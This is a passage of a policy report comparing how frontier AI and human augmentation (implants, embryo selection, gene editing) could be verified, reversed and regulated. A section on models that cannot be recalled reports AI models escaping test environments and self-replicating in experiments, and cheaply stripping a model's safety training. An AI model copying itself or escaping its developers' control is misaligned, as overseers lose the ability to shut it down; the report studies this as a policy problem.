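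Once a device is implanted, progress depends on the patient, who needs time to heal and to practice using it. Engineers can age an implant's materials quickly in hot salt water, but they have no similarly quick way to learn how brain tissue will react over ten years. Alexander says in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that many leading companies are now concentrating on long-term evidence about safety and everyday use. Neuralink's new trial will continue to assess "long-term safety and reliability" at several hospitals, according to a company statement quoted by The News International.

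The same limit applies more strongly to genetic methods. AI could improve predictions from DNA and help scientists turn stem cells into eggs, perhaps cutting decades of laboratory work to a few years, but the children would still take about 20 years to grow up.

An AI that is capable enough might find a safe way to make adults much more intelligent, which would remove that wait. But augmentation would then arrive after the kind of AI it was supposed to help people control. Under a halt, researchers would have to rely on narrower programs, such as those that decode brain signals, and could expect to save less time.

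### Different timetables for rules

International negotiations are slow compared with AI development. UNESCO spent six years on neurotechnology and produced a non-binding text. If quarterly sales of AI computing power kept doubling every nine months for six years, they would grow about 250-fold. Growth may well slow before then, but a treaty written around today's models could be obsolete by the time governments ratified it. Work on AI rules needs to start early, and an institution needs the power to revise them without a new treaty each time.

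Governments can be more patient with augmentation if they use the time to collect evidence. They could require long-term records of implant recipients and, with parents' consent, follow children whose parents selected them for predicted intelligence. They could also agree to review the rules when a company first seeks to test an implant in healthy people, or when doctors first report a healthy child born from an egg made from stem cells. Both events would come years before strong augmentation is widespread. Governments have less time with headsets because many people already use them.

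A joint treaty would require both fields to be regulated on the same timetable. If negotiators waited for good evidence on implants and embryos, they would leave AI unregulated during the years when rules might matter most. If they moved at the speed AI requires, they would have to set limits on augmentation before anyone knew which methods worked.

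## What inspectors could detect

A limit on AI or augmentation will reassure rival governments only if each can check that the others are keeping it. For frontier AI, inspectors can count chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and use enough electricity to need large cooling plants. No existing route to augmentation depends on anything so scarce and bulky, and some leave almost nothing for an inspector to find.

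### Counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make AI chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced chips, and three firms supply their fast memory. Inspectors at these plants could record every new AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. There, cameras, power meters and network measurements would show roughly what the chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun a declared job to see whether the results matched. If doubts remained, they could order the operator to cut the power.

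Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it, and the large data centres in Epoch's catalogue hold only 15 per cent of the chips.

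Most proposed agreements rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which training a model requires permission or is banned. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while other proposals would allow up to 10²⁷. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a cluster of N chips would reach MIRI's limit in 10²⁴ ÷ (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

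| H100 chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

Satellites can usually find the largest of these sites but not the smaller two, so a violator could break MIRI's limit within a month at a site that looked like a supermarket. A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to enforce because even 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach it. However, it would also permit far more powerful models.

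The evidence on satellite detection is thin because it comes from one study. Its software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but their work would be harder if a government deliberately hid a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

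### How a threshold weakens

If better algorithms keep cutting the computation a job needs by two-thirds each year, a job that takes 100 chips ten months today would take the same chips about 11 days three years from now. Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

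Developers could also split a training run among several small sites. If the software needed little communication between sites, ten clusters of 1,000 chips might do nearly as much work as one large cluster without any of them being conspicuous. Training on ordinary gaming chips would be even harder to detect, because most proposals call for tracking only specialised AI chips.

A training limit also doesn't stop people from using models already released. Running or adapting a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than creating it. MIRI's draft sets a lower limit for adaptation, 10²³ operations, which 1,000 H100s would reach in three days. Blue research, the search for new theoretical ideas, may need almost no specialised chips. Controlling compute is therefore useful, but it becomes less effective each year.

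### Implants

An army that wanted to give its soldiers brain implants would need durable electrodes, low-power chips, decoding software and a surgical team. Few companies can make electrodes that work well in the brain for a long time, so these companies are the closest equivalent to the makers of AI chips. UNIDIR suggests export controls on BCIs, high-resolution neural sensors and AI models trained on brain data. But implants would be easier to smuggle than AI chips, because a frontier AI model needs thousands of chips while a soldier needs only one implant, and a suitcase could hold enough implants for a whole unit. Many more factories can also make the chips used in implants, which are simpler than those used for AI.

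Inspectors could track surgical robots, but only some implants require them. Neuralink uses one because its electrode threads are too fine for a surgeon to insert by hand. NEO and Synchron's implant do not need a robot because neither puts threads into brain tissue, and many hospitals already have surgeons who could learn to implant them.

Civilian implants generate records because companies register their trials, regulators publish approvals and hospitals send bills. In March 2025, China's healthcare security agency added fees for implanting and removing invasive BCIs to its guideline on neural care, according to Gielas. Billing records could therefore show how many of these operations civilian hospitals perform. But a military hospital running a secret programme would not need to register a trial or bill an insurer.

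An X-ray or CT scan would usually reveal electronics in a person's head, but not their purpose. Thousands of patients have deep brain stimulators or cochlear implants, and an army could give healthy soldiers the same model it uses to treat veterans. The software and the connected machine would differ, but engineers could change both before an inspection. The best clue might be the person's health, since a healthy 25-year-old has no medical need for a brain implant. Inspectors would need medical records to know that the person was healthy.

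### The captured soldier

Captors would have to solve this problem quickly and without the other side's help. They might not notice a prisoner's implant, let alone know whether it still worked. UNIDIR warns that this could encourage perfidy, a war crime that includes pretending to surrender in order to attack. Prisoners could also come to harm, because the captors' doctors might be unable to diagnose or treat a fault in a classified device.

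UNIDIR wants a reliable third party to confirm that a captured soldier has switched off an implant. The International Committee of the Red Cross would be an obvious candidate because it already visits prisoners of war. Its engineers could scan the prisoner in a room that blocks radio signals and check for transmissions before and after the prisoner used the switch. Finding no transmissions would not prove that the implant was completely off, because it might still be recording or waiting to restart. To be certain, the engineers would need the design documents, which the soldier's army would be reluctant to share.

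Captors may not need to be certain whether a prisoner has an implant that can summon a strike. Holding the prisoner where radio signals are blocked would remove most of the danger, because the implant could not reach a receiver. Blocking signals would be much harder on a battlefield, where soldiers decide within seconds whether to accept a surrender.

### Headsets

UNIDIR reports that people can already pilot a drone or a four-legged robot with a commercial wearable device. The sensors, amplifiers and wireless chips in such devices are cheap, and similar parts go into sleep trackers and heart monitors. An army could buy headsets from a shop, and its soldiers could take them off before inspectors arrived.

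Inspectors might do better to examine the weapon. Gielas mentions the option of banning direct BCI control of weapons. Under such a ban, inspectors could check whether a drone's control software can accept brain signals. Few armies would let foreigners read that software, and engineers could add the feature after an inspection. But headsets add so little to a healthy person's ability that rivals would lose little by leaving them unchecked.

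### Selected embryos

Embryo selection for intelligence uses the same clinics, biopsies and sequencing machines as screening for disease. *Genome sequencing of human in vitro fertilisation embryos for pathogenic variation screening* (Murphy, Samarasekera et al., 2020) combines genetic tests on both parents with sequencing of DNA from embryo biopsies. Comparing the three genomes helps to find harmful variants, including new ones that neither parent carries. The same data can yield a predicted IQ score. If the clinic gave the parents a copy of the data, they could calculate the score on a laptop or send the file to a company abroad, and the clinic's records would show only a disease test.

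A child born through embryo selection has no visible mark of it, because the couple could have had the same child by chance. A group of selected children might still look unusual. Choosing the best of ten embryos gives a child a genetic score about 1.54 sibling standard deviations above what the parents' DNA would predict. About six in a hundred unselected children score that high, so one child's high score can't prove selection. But the average for ten unselected children from different families has a standard deviation of only 1/√10, or 0.32. An average of 1.54 would be almost five times that, far too high to attribute to chance.

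Inspectors could therefore detect a selection programme from as few as ten families, provided they had DNA from parents and children and used the same score as the clinic. If their score had a correlation of only 0.5 with the clinic's, the average excess would halve and they would need about 40 families. They would also have to choose the right families, because in a country where IVF is common, a sample of all IVF births might contain too few selected children for them to detect the programme.

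The more powerful methods could be easier to detect. Chromosomes in an ordinary egg or sperm combine segments of the parent's two copies, so comparing a child's DNA with the parents' would show whether the child had inherited every chromosome intact. A child of iterated embryo selection would have genetic parents who never developed beyond embryos, which a family DNA test could reveal.

### Edited genomes

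A person's genome can differ from the standard reference sequence at 4 to 5 million positions, according to *Efficient identification of de novo mutations in family trios*. Nearly all of these differences are inherited, but a child also has 44 to 82 new single-letter changes and three to nine small insertions or deletions. An inspector with only the child's DNA would struggle to distinguish an edit from ordinary variation. If both parents' DNA were also available, the inspector could exclude the inherited differences and examine fewer than a hundred changes.

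Research on mice shows why the parents' DNA matters. Scientists looking for accidental edits had compared edited mice with others of the same strain, but could not reliably tell new mutations from inherited differences. In *No unexpected CRISPR-Cas9 off-target activity*, Iyer, Boroviak and colleagues (2018) sequenced 8 parents and 19 embryos, including 10 edited embryos. The parents' DNA let them identify the new mutations, and they found no sign of unexpected damage from the editing.

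Even when inspectors find a new genetic change, they may not be able to tell what caused it, as plant scientists have found with edited crops. *Detection and Identification of Genome Editing in Plants* concludes that unknown edits usually can't be found without prior information. According to *Roads Forward for European GMO Policy*, no test can show whether a change to a single DNA letter was natural or edited.

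Imprecise gene editing is easier to detect than precise editing because tools that cut DNA often produce different small insertions and deletions at the same place in different cells, whereas natural mutations are more scattered. *Comprehensive assessment of on- and off-target mutagenesis via lipid nanoparticle delivery* uses this pattern to identify edits in laboratory cells by searching for sites with at least three versions. A precise edit made before an embryo's first cell divided would not leave this pattern.

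Editing for intelligence should be easier to detect than editing a single disease gene. A 30-point gain might take about 150 edits, which is more than all the new mutations a child normally has. The edits would also fall at positions that geneticists had linked to intelligence, a pattern that chance could not explain. Without the parents' DNA, however, inspectors might be unable to pick out the edits among millions of ordinary differences, because each edit might copy a variant that many people already carry. *The role of de novo mutations in adult-onset neurodegenerative disorders* notes that researchers often cannot get parental samples for adults, and a government hiding a programme could refuse to supply them.

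### How He Jiankui was found out

The scientist He Jiankui's project, which led to the birth of twins from edited embryos in 2018, came to light because he wanted to publish it in *Nature*, not because of genetic surveillance. *Nature* requires authors to register clinical trials. On 8 November, after the birth, he posted a description of the trial, its supposed ethics approval and genetic data on a Chinese register, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

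A reporter for MIT Technology Review found documents that described recruiting couples, editing embryos and testing fetuses as late as 24 weeks. The documents also indicated that one fetus was a mosaic of cells with different edits. The magazine published the story, *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies*, on 25 November 2018, and the scientist announced the births in YouTube videos almost immediately afterwards. Organisers of a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong, where he was due to speak that week, apparently had not known about the births.

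Earlier safeguards had failed. The hospital named in the ethics approval denied reviewing the study and said the signatures were forged, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. The fathers in the trial had HIV, and China restricted fertility treatment for parents with the virus. The project probably got around that restriction by switching blood samples and keeping many of the fertility staff uninformed.

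Some outsiders knew about the project. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, heard about the plan before the pregnancies and called it "nuts". The Scientist's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* relays a report that Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser, regularly received data from the trial. Deem denies this. A safe way to report concerns might have exposed the project before the twins were born. In 2019 the World Health Organization was discussing how whistle-blowers could help, and an expert panel proposed that journals reject work from gene-editing projects missing from an international register.

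Registers are best at detecting people who want publicity. A secret government programme would not try to publish its work, but it would need many more staff than He Jiankui's team of ten, and any of them might reveal it. Even if a programme is exposed, the facts may remain unconfirmed. More than a year after He's announcement, the gene-editing scientist Dana Carroll knew of nobody outside the project who had tested the twins' blood to confirm the edits.

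### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when inspectors cannot easily tell peaceful work from hostile work. The convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but the United States and Britain dropped their demand for verification to get the Soviet Union to join. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons programme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, writes in *The INTENT Framework* (2025) that under a ban based on purpose, intent is hard to prove and a system for verifying it is hard to set up.

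A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may use the same organisms and equipment. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, recalls a Dutch remark from 1992 that nobody should expect to find a building with a sign announcing a biological weapons centre. Inspectors would also have a great many sites to check. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, counts about 17,000 institutions that published biology papers in 2022. It adds that tracking material, as nuclear inspectors track uranium, is less reliable in biology. A weapons maker could grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample.

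Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention before the talks collapsed in 2001. The planned organisation would have had about 250 staff and made around 100 visits and inspections a year, for $30 million. Instead, the convention has a support unit of four people. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention completed 162 visits to chemical facilities on a 2023 verification budget of $32 million, so cost alone does not explain the failure. Revill sees a "yawning gap" between what is technically feasible and what is politically possible.

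Verification of the Biological Weapons Convention is back on the agenda, but in August 2026 the working group had only five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Zakaria and Naik (2025) consider it impossible to verify all biological research. They would watch for warning signs such as unusual purchases, and grade each country's compliance instead of simply declaring it compliant or non-compliant.

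Inspectors might be able to detect augmentation in a similar way. They would have reason to question an army laboratory that bought many electrodes, hired neurosurgeons and stopped publishing. But a classified programme to treat wounded soldiers could show the same signs, so if a treaty allowed therapy, inspectors would again have to argue about intent.

### Inspecting people

Inspecting people for augmentation raises concerns about privacy and health that inspecting chips does not. Inspectors can open a server, copy its logs or switch it off, though the data centre's owner may object because of trade secrets or national security. To check for augmentation, they might have to scan a soldier's head, read a patient's file or take a sample of a child's DNA. The DNA could also reveal disease risks or show that the child's presumed father is not the biological father.

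Random sampling would work well in principle. If 200 of an army's 10,000 special-forces soldiers had implants, scanning 100 at random would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one. In practice, a CT scan would expose healthy people to radiation for no medical benefit. Soldiers with implants would probably refuse the scan if they could, and consent would mean little if refusal were not allowed. An army could also leave its augmented soldiers off the list from which inspectors drew the sample.

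Testing children is harder to justify, since they cannot consent to being augmented or inspected. After the twins were born, some people argued that scientists should leave them alone and perhaps never tell them about the experiment. A treaty that required regular DNA tests of such children would use them as evidence against their own government.

Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by comparing totals. If a supplier had sold 500 implants and hospitals reported 450 operations, inspectors could ask where the other 50 were without examining anyone. They could visit fertility laboratories to look for stem-cell or editing equipment and leave the families alone. These checks would catch careless cheating by declared companies and clinics, but would probably miss an army that made its own implants. For each technology, inspectors would have the following to work with:

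| Technology | Scarce input | Visible trace | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier AI | Advanced chips | Chip sales, power use, cooling plants | Small or linked sites, better algorithms |
| Using released AI models | None, for smaller models | Little outside large data centres | Private copies |
| Implanted BCIs | Durable electrodes, surgical teams | Scans, supplier and hospital records | Military hospitals, a medical cover story |
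| Worn BCIs | None | None once the user removes the device | Ordinary consumer purchases |
| Embryo selection | Genetic data to build the score | High scores across a group of families | A disease test as cover, private scoring |
| Germline editing | Skilled embryo editors | New changes, if parents' DNA is available | Precise edits, no parental samples |
| Eggs or sperm from stem cells | Specialist laboratories and staff | Laboratory records, sometimes unusual inheritance | A fertility-research cover story |

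## What can be undone

A government can switch off an undeclared data centre, but a soldier's implant or a child's edited genome may be permanent. Undoing a technology can mean restoring one person to their earlier state, ending its use across a society, or preventing others from building it again. Some technologies are easy to undo in one of these senses but nearly impossible in another.

### Taking an implant out

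Drugs and headsets are the simplest cases. The body clears half a dose of modafinil in about 15 hours, so about 1 per cent remains after four days. A headset stops acting on its user when they take it off, although the maker may keep the recordings.

Surgeons can remove most implants, but removal means a second brain operation. Some of the best safety data come from BrainGate, a long-running American research programme. In 2023 Daniel Rubin and colleagues reported 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, among 14 paralysed participants who had lived with electrodes in the cortex for an average of 872 days. None of these events required surgeons to remove an implant or left anyone permanently more disabled. But Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, caution that the balance of risk and benefit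 may be quite different for healthy soldiers.

NSCEB's staff write that many implants fail after the first year, because signals degrade or mechanical faults shorten battery life. They give no patient data of their own, and the BrainGate figures suggest that some implants do better. An implant can lose much of its signal without becoming useless. In 2024, about 85 per cent of the electrode threads came out of Noland Arbaugh's brain within weeks of his Neuralink operation. The company left the device in place and recovered the lost performance by changing the software.

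People who use an implant for a long time come to rely on it, which creates a different difficulty. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received a device in 2010 that warned her of approaching seizures. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and surgeons later removed the device against her wishes, although she had tried to buy it. She told researchers that it had become part of her. Keeping a device can also disturb a person's sense of self. Kamienski reports that some patients with deep brain stimulators felt "like a machine", as if their actions were no longer their own.

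### When the maker stops

Second Sight, a Californian company, sold a retinal implant called the Argus II to people who had lost their sight. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small processor, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light that helped them find doorways or follow a line on the ground. More than 350 people received one.

The company stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, and laid off most of its staff the following year. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that users whose glasses or processors broke had to look for second-hand parts, and that one user whose doctors wanted an MRI scan struggled to find out whether it was safe. UNIDIR adds that users were at risk of infection and illness, and that some lost vision.

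Second Sight came close to collapse but survived, and merged with another firm in 2022, so UNIDIR is mistaken in attributing what it calls "neuroabandonment" to the company's bankruptcy. A rule that protected patients only when a maker became insolvent would not have helped these users. A better rule would require every maker to set aside money for repairs and removals before selling its first implant, and to deposit its designs with someone who could take over. China approved an implant for commercial use in March 2026, so it already needs such a rule.

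### Soldiers after service

Armies that gave implants to healthy recruits would have to decide what to do with the devices when those recruits left. UNIDIR, citing Kamienski's 2025 article *Soldiers or Weapons?*, warns that after long use a soldier's brain may treat a neural device as an extension of the body, so removing it could have psychological and physical effects. The army may want the implant back as military equipment, but it has no right to take it if the implant is part of the veteran's body.

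In *No Longer “Super”* (2025), Hereth and colleagues give the example of a soldier whose implant detects hidden enemies by sensing electric fields. An army might insist on switching it off at discharge for security reasons. The veteran would then lose a sense that had shaped their experience of the world, which could amount to a new disability. Hereth and colleagues argue that such a loss could damage a soldier's identity and autonomy, and that armed forces would therefore owe long-term care. Annett, Shook and Giordano write in *Super Soldiers or Social Burden?* (2025) that reversing an enhancement will be just as experimental as giving it.

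Leaving the implant in place also has drawbacks. The veteran would need software updates and medical care for a device whose design might be secret, and an unsupported implant could be vulnerable to hacking. UNIDIR therefore wants armies to plan for the equipment's maintenance and secure decommissioning when they buy it. Henschke (2019), in *Militaries and the duty of care to enhanced veterans*, notes that enhancements may be "permanent, persistent or protracted". *From Enhancement to Disenhancement to De-enhancement* (2025) argues that the army's duty continues even if the problems begin after service ends.

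These ethical arguments concern hypothetical veterans, and Leggett's experience is closer to evidence than anything armies have published. The arguments still support settling the terms before the first healthy recruit has surgery, because a recruit cannot give informed consent without knowing who will pay for care at 60 or whether the army may take the device back.

### Changes that children inherit

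Embryo selection cannot be reversed, because the resulting child has no earlier state to restore. An edited child's original DNA sequence could in principle be restored, but this would face the same obstacles as using gene therapy to enhance an adult.

Both edits and the advantage from embryo selection can pass to descendants. Each parent passes on half of their genes, so if someone with a genetic gain of 30 IQ points has children with a partner of average genetic score, the children would keep about 15 points on average, and the grandchildren 7 or 8. The family's advantage shrinks with each generation, but the variants behind it need not disappear from the population. Each copy has an even chance of passing to each child, so if couples have two children on average, the expected number of copies stays the same. Editing, unlike selection, can also introduce a harmful mistake that no ancestor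 had.

Descendants could remove a known mistake by screening their embryos, as clinics already do for disease. If a parent carries the edit on one of a pair of chromosomes, about half of their embryos will lack it. With ten edits on ten different chromosomes, only about one embryo in a thousand would lack them all. Removing the 150 edits that a 30-point gain might take would be impractical.

To remove inherited edits from its population, a government would have to control who had children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws in the twentieth century, and no acceptable treaty could require anything similar. Rules on inherited edits therefore have to apply before a clinic transfers the embryo to the womb.

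### Models that cannot be recalled

Releasing an AI model may be easy to reverse or may be irreversible, depending on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and restored an earlier version within days.

A company that publishes the weights gives up that power. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down but could not retrieve the copies. Later that year Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, its successor, for less than $200. A released model becomes outdated, and running a large one takes expensive chips, so governments could still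 restrict its use in data centres. But the model will still be able to do the same dangerous things in ten years unless defences improve.

An AI that escaped control could be harder still to stop. If a model leaves its test environment, as the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did, its developer can still shut it down as long as the weights stay on the developer's machines. Shutting it down there would not stop copies running elsewhere. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University instructed two open models to copy themselves, and the models succeeded in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. The models had access to their own files and no security team was trying to stop them, so the test was much easier than a real escape. After a real escape, people would have to find every copy while the system might be making more.

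### Skills and files

Banning a technology does not remove the knowledge of how to make it, although some kinds of knowledge fade. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, because building them depends on practical skills that people lose when they stop practising. Engineers in the United States later faced this problem on a small scale when they struggled to reproduce a warhead material code-named Fogbank. Few records of the process remained, and most of the people who knew it had left.

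Implants depend on similar skills. If every hospital and manufacturer stopped making and implanting them for a generation, their successors would have the published papers but would need to relearn much of the surgery and electrode-making. A genetic score is much easier to preserve because it is a list of variants and their weights. AI weights are easier still to reuse, because anyone with the file can use the finished capability without knowing how to produce it. Governments that want to contain this knowledge therefore have to act before scores and AI weights are published, but they have longer to act on implants.

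### Dependence

A technology may be hard to withdraw even if every user could safely give it up. Suppose an army adopts an implant that lets one drone operator do the work of twenty, and cuts its operators from 2,000 to 100. If doctors find a serious fault ten years later, switching off the implants would leave the army 1,900 trained operators short. Its commanders would have a strong motive to dispute the doctors' findings. Employers who had redesigned jobs around enhanced workers would face a similar problem, as would schools that had raised their standards because most pupils took an enhancement drug.

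This can happen quickly with AI too. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI had complete technical control over the model, but its customers' attachment limited what it was willing to do.

Augmented people could resist the withdrawal of their technology more effectively than an AI company's customers could. They would vote, bring lawsuits and hold office, and parents would defend the interests of augmented children. *Neuroethics beyond Normal* (Shook and Giordano, 2016) calls reversibility "the core problem, not the easy answer", because augmented people may refuse to have their abilities decommissioned. A later ban could stop new operations or embryo selection, but the people already augmented would remain. If they kept an advantage that the law denied to everyone else, the ban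 might cause resentment. Governments therefore need to decide on limits while a technology is still optional for the institutions that use it.

### Is gradual change safer?

People often consider augmentation safer than AI because it would spread slowly. Beren expects 10 to 20 years of warning after the first strongly augmented children are born, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise people's abilities slowly. Slow spread helps only if people discover a fault before it affects too many others, which depends on how long the fault takes to appear.

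Two drugs given to pregnant women show how a harm can continue for longer when it takes years to appear. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and came off the market in 1961, because the harm was visible at birth. Doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES for about three decades before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer in patients' daughters, most of whom fell ill in their teens.

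A harmful effect of embryo selection on the adult mind could stay hidden for as long. If B selected children are born in the first year, the number born each year grows at a rate g, and the fault appears after L years, the number born before anyone notices is:

B × ((1 + g)ᴸ − 1) ÷ g

If there are 1,000 births in the first year, births grow by 10 per cent a year and a fault appears at age 20, about 57,000 people would be affected before anyone saw it. At 25 per cent growth, the figure would be about 343,000. A fault visible within a year would affect only the first 1,000. The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users reached far more people, but the company could correct it for all of them at once.

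Early warning may not be enough either. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but car makers and oil companies built their products around it, and the last country stopped selling it for cars only in 2021. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Ending the sales did not restore the ability people had lost as children.

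Augmentation is easier to correct than an escaped AI, which could spread faster than people could respond. But inherited augmentation is harder to correct than an ordinary AI product on its owner's servers, because its faults may take decades to appear and then last for a lifetime or longer.

### When rules have to be in place

Hereth and colleagues recall a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee which changes it needs. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. The dilemma is mild for a headset and severe for an edited embryo, so the deadline for a rule differs from one technology to another:

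| Technology | Latest point for a preventive rule | What people can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and headsets | Before institutions depend on them | Stop using them |
| Implants | Before surgery | Repair, switch off or remove them, at some risk |
| Embryo selection | Before transfer to the womb | Stop further selection |
| Germline editing | Before transfer to the womb | Screen the next generation for known edits |
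| AI on its owner's servers | Before release if a fault could do lasting harm | Switch it off or restore an earlier version |
| Released AI weights | Before publication | Limit large-scale use and improve defences |
| AI that could escape | Before it can reach outside computers | Search for copies, perhaps without finding them all |

Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still change after they learn more. A regulator could apply this by requiring companies to show that a headset cannot do the job before they test an implant in healthy people. An AI developer could likewise offer a new model only through its own servers for a year before publishing the weights. Both steps would give people time to discover some harms while they could still act, without requiring anyone to predict every harm.

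## Which AI and security rules could cover augmentation

Regulators can meet deadlines like these only if they already have power over the technology or can get it in time. Treasury officials, export-control agencies, medical regulators and military lawyers all have some power over BCIs, and a few also have some over genetic selection. Legislators gave them these powers for other purposes. An American proposal to stop investors from funding Chinese companies comes closest to treating BCIs and AI alike.

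### The US investment proposal

Since January 2025, the US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. On 22 October 2026 it proposed adding biotechnology, including BCIs. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) divides technologies into two tiers. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving "notifiable" technologies, and may not make certain deals involving "prohibited" ones, which would include BCIs.

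The ban would apply to investment in companies that develop or produce BCIs or their software. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), its definition covers systems that "enable interaction between the brain and its environment", whether invasive, partly invasive, non-invasive or hybrid. The ban would therefore cover start-ups that sell EEG headsets as well as makers of surgical implants. Read literally, the definition might also include cochlear implants.

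Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) points out that the proposed BCI investment ban has no technical threshold, such as a number of electrodes, and no test of what the device is for. The proposal would ban investment in quantum sensing only when the product is meant for the military, government intelligence or mass surveillance. The BCI ban would also cover small deals, because the $50,000 minimum applies only to notifiable technologies.

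The proposal would give AI the same blanket treatment. The current rules sort AI investments by the system's purpose and the compute used to train it. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the Treasury would drop both tests because AI is advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify the advanced models. The proposal would ban investment in any "super intelligence system", the US government's current name for AI of any ability.

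The US Treasury's proposed outbound investment rule covers both BCIs and AI, but its biotechnology list also includes vaccines, biofuels and laboratory automation. Being on that list therefore doesn't show that the government thinks BCIs could produce a mind able to overpower everyone else. The Treasury's reasons for including BCIs are also thin. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, quotes the Treasury's list of security risks, which places "the development of brain-computer interfaces" beside the spread of biological weapons. Unlike the spread of biological weapons, developing BCIs is not in itself a harm, so the Treasury would have to explain what harm it expects.

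Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to require investors to report biotechnology deals first, so that officials could learn where the risks lay. The existing programme has produced roughly 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI in about 21 months. An outright ban on BCI investments would produce no such notifications, because investors who obeyed it would have no deals to report.

The legal basis for US limits on investment abroad is a law that Congress passed in December 2025. It names five sectors and, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, lets the Treasury add technologies that help a rival's military, surveillance or cyber operations. Its provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. An older American law lets the government block foreign investment in US firms that hold critical technology or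 sensitive personal data.

The proposed ban has large gaps. It would bind Americans and, to some extent, the foreign companies they control, but other foreign investors could still fund Chinese BCI makers. Americans could generally still buy publicly traded shares, and ordinary licensing and supply contracts would remain legal. Chinese BCI companies are also attracting far more investment than last year, so they could replace lost American money with domestic funds. Rhodium Group expects the US government to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, which would close some of these gaps.

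Even then, the result would be a coalition against particular countries rather than a global agreement. The ban would apply to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but would not limit what American companies or armed forces could build. China would get nothing in return, and its officials might reasonably conclude that the United States wants to stay ahead. China is already adding to its own restrictions on outbound investment.

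As of 5 December 2026, the proposal is not in force. Comments close on 7 December, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. It has asked how to target the biotechnology restrictions and acknowledged that they could create risks to public health, but none of its questions is specifically about BCIs. One improvement would be to copy the quantum-sensing test and ban investment only in BCIs meant for military, intelligence or surveillance use. That would spare most medical companies, though officials would again have to judge a developer's intentions.

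### Export controls

Export controls can stop the sale of equipment, software and know-how, which the investment rules mostly don't cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), the US agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, first asked about BCIs in 2018 in a broad review of emerging technologies. In October 2021 it held a consultation on BCIs alone. It asked whether they could give the United States or an adversary a military or intelligence advantage, how AI would affect them, and whether controls on software would harm American leadership more or less than controls on hardware.

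The agency described a BCI as a direct, two-way link between the brain and an external device. This definition is narrower than the Treasury's and, read strictly, would exclude a headset that only records. The agency also noted that perhaps 15 to 30 per cent of people could not produce brain signals strong enough to operate a BCI, which would seriously limit an army's use of the technology.

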